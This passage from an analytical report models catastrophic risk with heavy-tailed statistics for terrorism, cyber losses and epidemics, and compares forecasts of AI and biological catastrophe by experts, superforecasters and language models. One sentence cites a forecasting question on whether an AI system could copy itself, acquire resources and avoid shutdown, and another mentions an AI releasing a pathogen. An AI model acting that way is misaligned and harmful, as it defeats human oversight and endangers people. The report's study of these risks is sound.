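This expression is the *survival function*, and α is the *tail index*. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1, events at least ten times as large are ten times as rare. With 1.5 they are 32 times as rare, and with 0.7 they are only five times as rare.

Published exponents are easy to misread because researchers report them in different forms. Clauset and his co-authors use α for the exponent of the density, the curve that shows how common each size is. That exponent is one higher than the tail index. Specialists in extreme events often report ξ, which is 1 divided by the tail index. The table converts the published figures for four kinds of harm.

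| Kind of harm | Published figure | Tail index | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | Density exponent 2.4 | 1.4 | Finite |
| Personal records lost in a data breach | Tail index 0.7 | 0.7 | Infinite |
| Deaths in historical epidemics | ξ = 1.62 | 0.62 | Infinite |
| Yearly death rate in epidemics | ξ = 1.40 | 0.71 | Infinite |

If the tail index is above 1, the mean is

mean = m × α / (α − 1)

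A tail index of 1.5 gives a mean of three times the minimum, and 1.1 gives 11 times. At 1 or below the mean is infinite, and at 2 or below the variance is infinite. If events are sorted into bands, each ten times as large as the one before, then with an index of 1 the events in each band are ten times as rare and ten times as large as those in the band below. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and the sum grows without limit. With an index of 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one below it. Each event is still finite, but the average keeps rising as the record gets longer.

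Even when the mean is finite, the average of past losses usually falls short of it. With a tail index of 1.1, about two thirds of the mean comes from events more than 66 times the minimum, and a record of 100 events contains only about one of those. The average of a typical record that long is about 5 times the minimum, while the true mean is 11 times. About nine in ten such records give an average that is too low, and the rest contain a very large event and give one that is far too high. With an index of 1.5 the problem is mild, with a typical average of about 2.7 instead of 3.

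An analyst can estimate the index directly from n events above the minimum:

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / m)

The standard error of the estimated tail index α is about α divided by the square root of n, the number of disasters. An estimate of 1.1 from 25 disasters has a standard error of 0.22, so the true index could be between about 0.7 and 1.5, and the true mean severity could be anything from three times the minimum to infinity.

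The data may not follow a power law. The usual alternative is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Its mean is always finite, but it can look almost the same as a power law over the range of sizes that a record covers. Clauset and his co-authors therefore recommend testing whether the power law is plausible, then comparing it with the alternatives. Short records often contain too little data to show which distribution fits better. When *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) applied such a test to artificial lognormal data, the test wrongly accepted the power law for samples of up to about 300.

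### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism has the best data of the three kinds of harm. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 to ask whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were an outlier. Attacks that killed at least ten people fit a power law with a tail index of 1.4, which implies an average of 35 deaths per attack in that group.

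Clauset and Woodard removed September 11 from their data on terrorist attacks, leaving a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people as the largest. They then drew 10,000 new samples at random from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each, and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more, the reported toll in New York.

| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance per attack | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
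|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, minimum fixed at 10 deaths | 2.7 in 100,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, minimum estimated from the data | 3.5 in 100,000 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 1.6 in 100,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 0.9 in 100,000 | 11% | 6–17% |

The stretched exponential is another curve that eventually falls faster than any power law. All of these curves fit the data acceptably. September 11 was six times as large as any other attack in the record, and the curves' estimates of the probability of an attack that size differ by a factor of three, but none of them makes it look like a fluke. The estimates would differ much more for an attack with 100,000 deaths.

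The tail also differs between kinds of attack. International attacks, where the attacker and the target come from different countries, made up 12% of the total but had a tail index of 0.93, and alone gave a 48% chance of an event that size. Unconventional weapons had a heavier tail than guns, knives and explosives, but chemical and biological attacks of any size were too rare to add much to the probability.

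Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021. Assuming about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, the chance was 19% to 46%, depending on which of the three types of curve they used. It was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000. The assumed number of attacks affected the forecast at least as much as the choice of curve.

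*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) warned against forecasting rare events from history alone. Someone relying on the record in 1864 would have expected no American president to be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were. Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a remarkably regular pattern, even though each attack depends on local circumstances. If the pattern is real, forecasters can use data on thousands of small attacks to estimate the risk of large ones, but a count of past presidential assassinations offers no similar data.

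### Cyber losses

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents, mainly in the United States, in which organisations lost control of people's personal data between 2000 and 2008. For incidents above about 70,000 records, they found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of incidents grew explosively until 2006, but the distribution of their sizes stayed the same throughout. With an index this low, doubling the period multiplies the total number of lost records by about 2.6, even if incidents happen no more often.

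The number of records breached doesn't measure financial loss, though, and studies of dollar losses disagree about the shape of the tail. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimated tail indices below 1 in most business sectors for losses from 2008 to 2020, and concluded that such losses might be uninsurable. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) found that a lognormal fitted better than a power law for all three loss types it examined. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) could not distinguish a lognormal from a power law with an upper limit for large hacking breaches since 2014.

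Even when a loss distribution has a finite mean, the mean can be far from a typical loss. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fitted a lognormal distribution to cyber losses, with a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, which is higher than 90% of the losses. Under that distribution, the chance that an incident costs at least $1 billion is about 1 in 500, and the chance that it costs at least $100 billion is about 1 in 130,000. A power law with an index of 0.7 and the same probability of a loss of at least $1 billion gives about 1 in 12,000 for $100 billion. An insurer with a few hundred claims couldn't tell which distribution was right, but the premium for covering a catastrophe would differ tenfold.

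Newer data suggests that the distribution of losses has also changed over time. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), a study of publicly reported security incidents from 2008 to 2024, found that the median loss rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million, while the cost of an extreme incident rose fivefold to $32 million. The extreme loss therefore fell from roughly 34 times the median to 11 times. By this measure losses have become less spread out, though changes in which incidents become public could explain part of that. A curve fitted to all those years together mixes several distributions.

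These studies provide little evidence about a single attack that hits thousands of organisations, because almost all their data comes from incidents that each affected one organisation. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to fill the gap with insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find claims that shared a cause, and identified more than 150 events with at least two victims. Only four of the events in that period cost $1 billion or more. They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in that year.

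A power law was plausible, with events becoming five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size (a tail index of about 0.7 to 0.85). Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, costing $100 billion to $250 billion, would happen about once in 206 years. That averages at most about $1.2 billion a year, far less than the roughly $500 billion baseline for everyday cybercrime. But with an index below 1, events ten times larger still would add even more to the average.

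The estimate depends on victim counts as a stand-in for cost. Henderson and colleagues expect events with the same number of victims to differ in cost by as much as a factor of ten, and one of their four billion-dollar events ranked only seventh by victims. It also extrapolates from five years of data to an event they expect once in two centuries.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for more than a third of the deaths. For the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.62, a tail index of 0.62, so the mean is apparently infinite. Errors of up to 20% in the historical death tolls didn't change this conclusion.

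Sampling error is a bigger problem. The standard error of ξ was 0.52, so the data are compatible with values from 0.6 to 2.6, and the mean is finite at the lower end of that range. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics and found that data simulated from it looked just like the real data. He also showed that the estimated tail index keeps rising as the analyst raises the minimum size, as happens when someone fits a power law to lognormal data. The power law was an adequate description only for the 21 largest epidemics, with more than about 350,000 deaths each.

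Corral's objection doesn't make epidemics less frightening, because his lognormal distribution implies an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the historical average. But more than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive, so it can't be right either.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They left out diseases that vaccines or treatments had ended. They measured intensity, the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills per year, rather than total deaths. They found a tail index of 0.71 over almost four orders of magnitude.

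The shape of this distribution seemed constant, but the number of epidemics a year varied ninefold, which changed the risk a great deal. Marani and colleagues estimate that the average recurrence time of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was 91 years when it happened and is 400 years today. Today's figure would fall to 127 years if new diseases emerged three times as often, a rate Marani and colleagues consider consistent with recent trends.

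In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated its recurrence time at less than 12,000 years. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. An epidemic that killed half the world in a year would be 88 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, and with a tail index of 0.71 it would be about 24 times as rare, or once in 9,600 years. But no epidemic in the data is close to that size, so the result depends on the curve keeping the same shape far beyond the data.

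### Upper limits

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite even if the data follow a power law with an index below 1. The size of the mean depends on the maximum possible death toll. The table shows the average death toll for events that kill at least 100,000 people, with any event that would exceed the maximum counted as equal to it.

| Tail index | Limit of 10 million | Limit of 100 million | Limit of 8 billion | No limit |
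|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 280,000 | 290,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 1.1 | 470,000 | 600,000 | 780,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.62 | 1.4 million | 3.5 million | 19 million | Infinite |

The limit hardly matters with an index of 1.5, but the estimate depends heavily on it with Cirillo and Taleb's index of 0.62. If the median expert in the biorisk survey is right that there is a 0.3% chance of such an epidemic in 2028, the expected deaths are about 4,000 with the lowest limit and 57,000 with the highest. Ending the range of severity at 10 million deaths, as Righetti does, is therefore a strong assumption about the tail. Fewer than one in ten of the historical epidemics killed more than that, but they account for most of the deaths.

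Cirillo and Taleb use a neater method than cutting the curve off. They transform every death toll Y into a new value Z with

Z = L − H × ln( (H − Y) / (H − L) )

where L is the smallest toll and H is the world's population, 7.7 billion in 2020. The formula leaves ordinary epidemics almost unchanged, so 10 million deaths become about 10.01 million. Half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, and a toll close to H becomes enormous. Since Z has no upper limit, they can fit a power law to it legitimately, then convert back to get a finite mean for the real death tolls. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the result was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million for the simple average. For all epidemics it was 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

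Monetary losses have no upper limit as firm as the one the world's population sets on deaths. They can exceed one year's world output (a little over $100 trillion), which is a natural choice of cap, because a disaster can reduce output for many years and destroy assets that took decades to build. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, 12 million deaths count as a $105 trillion loss, so an analyst who capped losses at one year's world output would treat every worse epidemic as equally bad.

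Some models put an unintentional upper limit on severity. SaferAI's PERT distributions stop at a maximum derived from each expert's range, so its cyberattack simulations can never produce a loss larger than the product of the experts' maximums.

### Building a disaster from its parts

The other approach is to describe one possible disaster and estimate how much harm it would do. For epidemics, the standard tool is a simulation that divides the population into people who can still catch the disease, people who are infected, and people who have recovered or died. If each case infects 1.5 others at the start and nobody responds, the simplest model predicts that 58% of people will eventually be infected. With a fatality rate of 0.1%, that would kill about 4.6 million people worldwide. If each case instead infects three others, 94% will be infected, and a fatality rate of 1% would mean 75 million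 deaths.

Such simulations can include factors that were absent from an epidemic in 1700, such as vaccines and government restrictions. Marani and colleagues cite modelling which found that Covid-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if nobody had tried to stop it. On their curve, the actual pandemic has a recurrence time of 59 years, while one eight times as intense has a recurrence time of 209 years.

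Cirillo and Taleb argue that officials should never use these models for precaution, because small errors in the inputs compound into enormous errors in the result. Taleb (2020) describes the mechanism in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. An epidemic's growth rate can have a thin-tailed distribution while the number of deaths follows a power law with an infinite mean. Suppose the daily growth rate averages 5% and follows an exponential distribution, in which high values quickly become very rare. After 30 days of unchecked growth, the number of cases follows a power law with an index of 1/(0.05 × 30), or 0.67. After 60 days, the index is 0.33. The mean is infinite in both cases because the index is below 1.

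This is a good argument against planning around one simulated epidemic, but a weaker one against running thousands of simulations with different growth rates and reporting the full range of results. It is weaker there because the simulations reproduce the heavy tail and show how an early response would shorten it.

Insurers write similar scenarios for cyberattacks. The insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major financial payments system. They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States and $470 billion in China (Claims Journal, 2023). Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports that they used three levels of severity, the mildest of which costs $2.2 trillion. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical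 cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that they put the probability at about 3.3%, or once in 30 years.

Extending the power law of Henderson and colleagues to $3.5 trillion gives a recurrence time of 1,300 to 4,200 years, which differs from the Lloyd's estimate by a factor of at least 40. The two don't count quite the same losses, since the Lloyd's figure is lost economic output over five years, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it at this size. The Lloyd's probability is a judgement about an event with no precedent, and extending the power law assumes that an attack on payments would be a larger version of the supplier breaches and software failures in the claims data.

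Other scenarios are much milder. An earlier study that Lloyd's took part in, *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, covered ransomware that spreads by itself. Henderson and colleagues cite work that traced how stoppages in one industry reduce output in industries that depend on it, and that found losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion across six extreme scenarios. A scenario's cost depends mostly on how long its writers assume the disruption lasts and how many substitutes people find. Writers who want to test an insurer's reserves have reason to choose a bad case. A scenario therefore gives one point on the risk curve, with a height set by judgement, and doesn't show how much harm lies beyond that point.

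### Whether the old tail applies to AI-enabled attacks

Analysts have reason to use past tails because these have been stable through large changes. Clauset and Woodard report that the power law for terrorism persisted for 40 years as organisations formed and dissolved and suicide attacks spread. Maillart and Sornette found the same distribution of breach sizes before and after 2006, and Marani and colleagues found that one curve fit very different diseases. If AI only makes attacks more frequent, an analyst can keep the historical tail and scale up the number of events.

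But AI could also make each attack worse, or make the largest attacks more common relative to small ones. The table shows how three changes would multiply the chance of a very deadly attack, starting from the terrorism data's index of 1.4 and minimum of ten deaths.

| Change | At least 10,000 deaths | At least 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attacks | × 2 | × 2 |
| Every attack twice as deadly | × 2.6 | × 2.6 |
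| Tail index falls from 1.4 to 1.2 | × 4 | × 16 |

The change in the tail index has the largest effect and is the hardest to observe. An uplift trial can't show how the sizes of successful attacks would be distributed. Measuring a tail index of about 1.4 to within 0.2 would take data on around 200 AI-enabled attacks that each killed at least ten people.

Clauset and Woodard say that their method assumes a stable process, and they list technology among the things likely to change it. The cyber data already shows such changes, since the median loss rose about fifteenfold in 15 years. Biological attacks pose a more basic problem because the terrorism record contains hardly any, and almost none of the epidemics on record were started deliberately. A deliberate attacker might choose a worse disease than nature usually produces, or might fail to start anything that spreads. Modern medicine would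 also save many people who would have died in the pre-1945 epidemics that Marani and colleagues used.

An analyst can still start from the historical tail and test how the result changes with a lower tail index, a higher limit, and a lognormal in place of the power law. For an AI-enabled epidemic, these choices can easily change expected deaths by a factor of ten, which is as large as most estimates of AI's effect on the epidemic's probability.

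## How wide the uncertainty is and how far groups disagree

Assumptions about the tail can change expected deaths by a factor of ten, but the choice of whom to ask can matter much more. To see how much, an analyst has to compare the gap between groups' typical answers with the spread within each group. Suppose the median superforecaster puts some catastrophe at 0.1% and the median specialist at 1%. If almost everyone is within a factor of two of their group's median, the groups hold different views, and an official's estimate will depend on which group they ask. If individual answers in both groups run from 0.001% to 10%, the tenfold gap is small relative to the spread, and the result depends more on who took part and how the analyst combined their answers.

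AI researchers disagree widely among themselves. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares language models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in a 2023 survey. The question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so the choice of average changes the result about threefold. The question gave no date, so some researchers may have been thinking about this century and others about the whole future.

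### The 2022 tournament

The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, whose forecasts of extinction from AI came up earlier, also forecast catastrophes. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The institute reports that the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it suggests that the experts expected about 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters about 11%.

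Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives median probabilities for an AI catastrophe of 12% for experts and 2% for superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians gives 25% and 19%, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen and roughly agreed on how likely one would be to kill everyone.

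The relative gap was much larger for disease. In a post on the tournament's biological questions, Bridget Williams and the institute report a median of 1.01% among biorisk experts for extinction by 2100 from natural or engineered pathogens, and 0.012% among superforecasters. But only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, half as many as completed the first, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the median a lot. The organisers also kept these questions out of the debate because they worried that participants would write down dangerous ideas, so the two groups had no chance to narrow the gap by persuading each other.

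Oddly, the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for specific routes to an epidemic, such as laboratory escapes and attacks with biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with these routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Another possible explanation is that the questions about weapons covered only attacks that killed at least 1,000 or 100,000 people, so the groups could agree on how often such attacks would happen but disagree about how bad the worst would be.

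Forecasters also disagreed about which past events to count. For natural epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, most teams started from about 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered this estimate, mainly because of modern medicine. For biological weapons, most counted only successful attacks, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions. Others wanted to include attempts.

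The months of debate hardly narrowed the gap on AI. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts were. This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely expects the danger to grow with AI's abilities would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and high long-range ones. The superforecasters' long-range forecasts can't be checked for decades either, so the same bias could have affected them.

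Recruitment probably contributed to the gap too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with only 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the evidence on each risk.

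The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, whom staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. Both groups estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups does not show how common such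 disagreement is.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The discussion didn't cause all of the concerned group's drop, because three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well.

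Disagreement about the next few years also explains little of the gap between the two sides. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more after such a finding, and concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. If every question removed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take about 13 such questions to halve it.

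The sides were much closer when asked about longer periods and a wider range of harms. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the more than 100-fold gap between their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 therefore comes from disagreement about how quickly AI will gain power and whether the outcome would meet a very strict definition.

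Some of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups also expected to change their own estimates if people they respected changed theirs. A respected person's change of mind can be a good sign of new evidence, but this influence also means that the members of a group aren't independent estimators.

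### The 272-expert Delphi

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the largest Delphi panel on AI risk between September and November 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. For each risk they said they knew about, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

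If companies and governments added no new measures, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for its use in cyberattacks and weapons. If companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. These probabilities are much higher than the tournament's, although they cover a much shorter period. The table compares them with the other groups' estimates.

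| Event | Time span | Estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters 2%, experts 12% | 6 |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% | 8 |
| Pathogens leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.012%, biorisk experts 1.01% | 84 |
| AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | By 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned experts 20% | 167 |
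| AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | AI researchers 5%, language models 10% | 2 |
| AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks kill over 1 million people, cost over $100 billion or do comparable harm | Five years to September 2030 | Delphi panel 21% (mean; the other rows are medians) | One group |

The tournament's definition of a catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths, 800 times as many as the Delphi's. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament estimates of the probability that AI causes such an event by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. If the death tolls of AI catastrophes had the same heavy tail as those of historical epidemics, with a tail index of 0.62 to 0.71, events 800 times as large would be roughly 60 to 115 times as rare. The Delphi's 21% would then become 0.2% to 0.3%, which is within the tournament range. This calculation extrapolates the tail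 a long way and measures every catastrophe by deaths alone, but it shows that the difference in definitions could explain most of the gap.

The experts could also call an outcome catastrophic without any deaths. Their scale covered ten kinds of harm, and a loss of $100 billion, a worldwide collapse of democracy or a global loss of privacy would each qualify. The thresholds are not equally severe. At Righetti's figure of $8.75 million per life, a million deaths are worth $8.75 trillion, almost 90 times the financial threshold. If experts added up losses over the five years, as the wording seems to allow, a 4% rise in global cybercrime losses would be enough, since 4% of $500 billion is $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not match.

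The figures are also means, and in the survey of AI researchers the mean was three times the median. The same could be true here, since Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than average, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field.

Combining the 18 probabilities as if the risks were independent would be a mistake, because many of the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent 10% risks would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about that combined probability.

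The panel's estimates are useful for comparing risks that the experts judged on the same scale, though each risk had a partly different group of experts. They are much less useful as probabilities of any particular disaster. Saeri and colleagues say that the totals are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, but the question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. That death toll is a thousandth of the one the panel considered, so the comparison is weak support for their estimates.

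### Language models as estimators

Language models are much cheaper to consult than experts. Both estimated only one of SaferAI's scenarios, ransomware against smaller businesses. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline success rates were already high and left little room to disagree. Errors in quantities can be much larger, and they multiply. If a language model's estimates of the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker are each 70% lower than the experts', its estimate of the number of attacks is 9% of theirs. The total risk could therefore differ by more than a factor of ten even if every probability matched.

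This doesn't prove the language models were wrong, because the human experts also disagreed widely about quantities. But if the models' estimates were too low in this scenario, they were probably too low in the other eight, which had no human panel for comparison.

In November 2026, 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey's question about extinction and disempowerment for Kauk's study. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large. The models agreed even more about the cause, and 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI.

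A reader might take this for a consensus of 241 forecasters, but the number of forecasters matters only if their errors are at least partly independent. When every pair of estimators has the same correlation r between their errors, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to two. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.1, so asking 241 models is hardly better than asking one. Nobody can measure the correlation for extinction, because that would require knowing the true answer.

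The models' errors are likely to be highly correlated. Developers train language models on much of the same text, including published surveys about AI risk, and then adjust their behaviour in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The newer half of the models agreed more closely than the older half, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points compared with 5.5, but didn't give higher estimates. If the published estimates are too high or too low, models that learned from them will share the error, and the narrow range of their answers won't reveal it.

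One result that doesn't look like simple repetition is that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) gave 7.0%, and one costing $16 gave 13.2%. Kauk considers it possible that the higher estimates reflect information the models have about their own abilities, but these models may also just be better at reproducing the arguments of worried experts. Kauk suggests testing whether models give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of their training data.

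### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

Disagreements this large also occur without AI, even when both sides publish their calculations. One example concerns experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals, which scientists use to study how a pandemic might start. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated the risk of an accident in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Their calculation had two steps:

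yearly chance of a pandemic = chance that a laboratory worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide

American records from high-containment laboratories showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Simulations and simpler models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infection would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gave an estimated 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. Such a pandemic could kill an estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion people.

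Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose group had done some of these experiments, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He estimated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is 3 million to 30 million times higher. At 2 million deaths per pandemic, their range gives 200 to 2,000 expected deaths a year from one laboratory, and Fouchier's figure gives about one death every 16,000 years.

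Some of the gap comes from the infection records. Fouchier objected to using the four recorded infections for influenza because none involved a virus. But zero viral infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, by the rule of three. With the Jeffreys prior, the best guess is 0.025%, an eighth of the original figure. Even that estimate favors Fouchier's position, because some of those laboratories didn't work with viruses. The records can therefore account for a factor of about eight of the gap.

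The remaining factor, at least 400,000, depends mostly on judgements about safeguards. Fouchier argued that the average laboratory did not represent his own, which had extra containment, highly trained and vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and plans for isolating anyone exposed. He also doubted that a virus that spreads between ferrets would necessarily spread between people. These are reasonable grounds for a lower estimate, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's average probably overstates the risk from an unusually careful laboratory. The size of the reductions is harder to justify, because six safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it a millionfold only if they failed independently.

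Antiviral drugs and isolation probably don't fail independently, because a worker who doesn't notice an exposure will use neither. If that happens in 1% of exposures, the two safeguards together can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 100, however well each works when used. Fouchier's calculation could also be wrong. Someone who gives his assumptions a 99.99% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby, should put the yearly risk at about 1 in 100 million, more than 300 times Fouchier's estimate.

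Further argument about the final probability can't resolve this disagreement, because no laboratory will run long enough to test either estimate. Researchers could use drills and audits to measure how often workers miss or fail to report an exposure. That rate would limit how much credit either side can give safeguards that depend on someone noticing.

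## Checking models of events that have never happened

The median expert in the 2025 biorisk survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if an AI model matched the best team of virologists on a test. A model has since matched them. At annual rates this low, it would take centuries of counting epidemics to tell the two estimates apart.

Suppose that one of the two is the true yearly probability and that both are equally plausible at the start. A year without an epidemic has a 99.7% chance of happening if the risk is 0.3%, and a 98.5% chance if it is 1.5%. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. The number of quiet years needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is

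n = ln(20) / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 247

Ten years without an epidemic would favor the lower figure by odds of only 1.13 to 1. An epidemic would be much stronger evidence because it is five times as likely under the higher figure, but a single epidemic would still favor that figure by at most 5 to 1. Distinguishing an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 0.2% would take about 3,000 years without an epidemic. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is implausible for AI.

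Researchers can't check a model against outcomes when the event it describes has never happened. They can test the model's inputs, which can be checked sooner, or look at how similar models performed in fields with a longer record.

### A laboratory trial of one input

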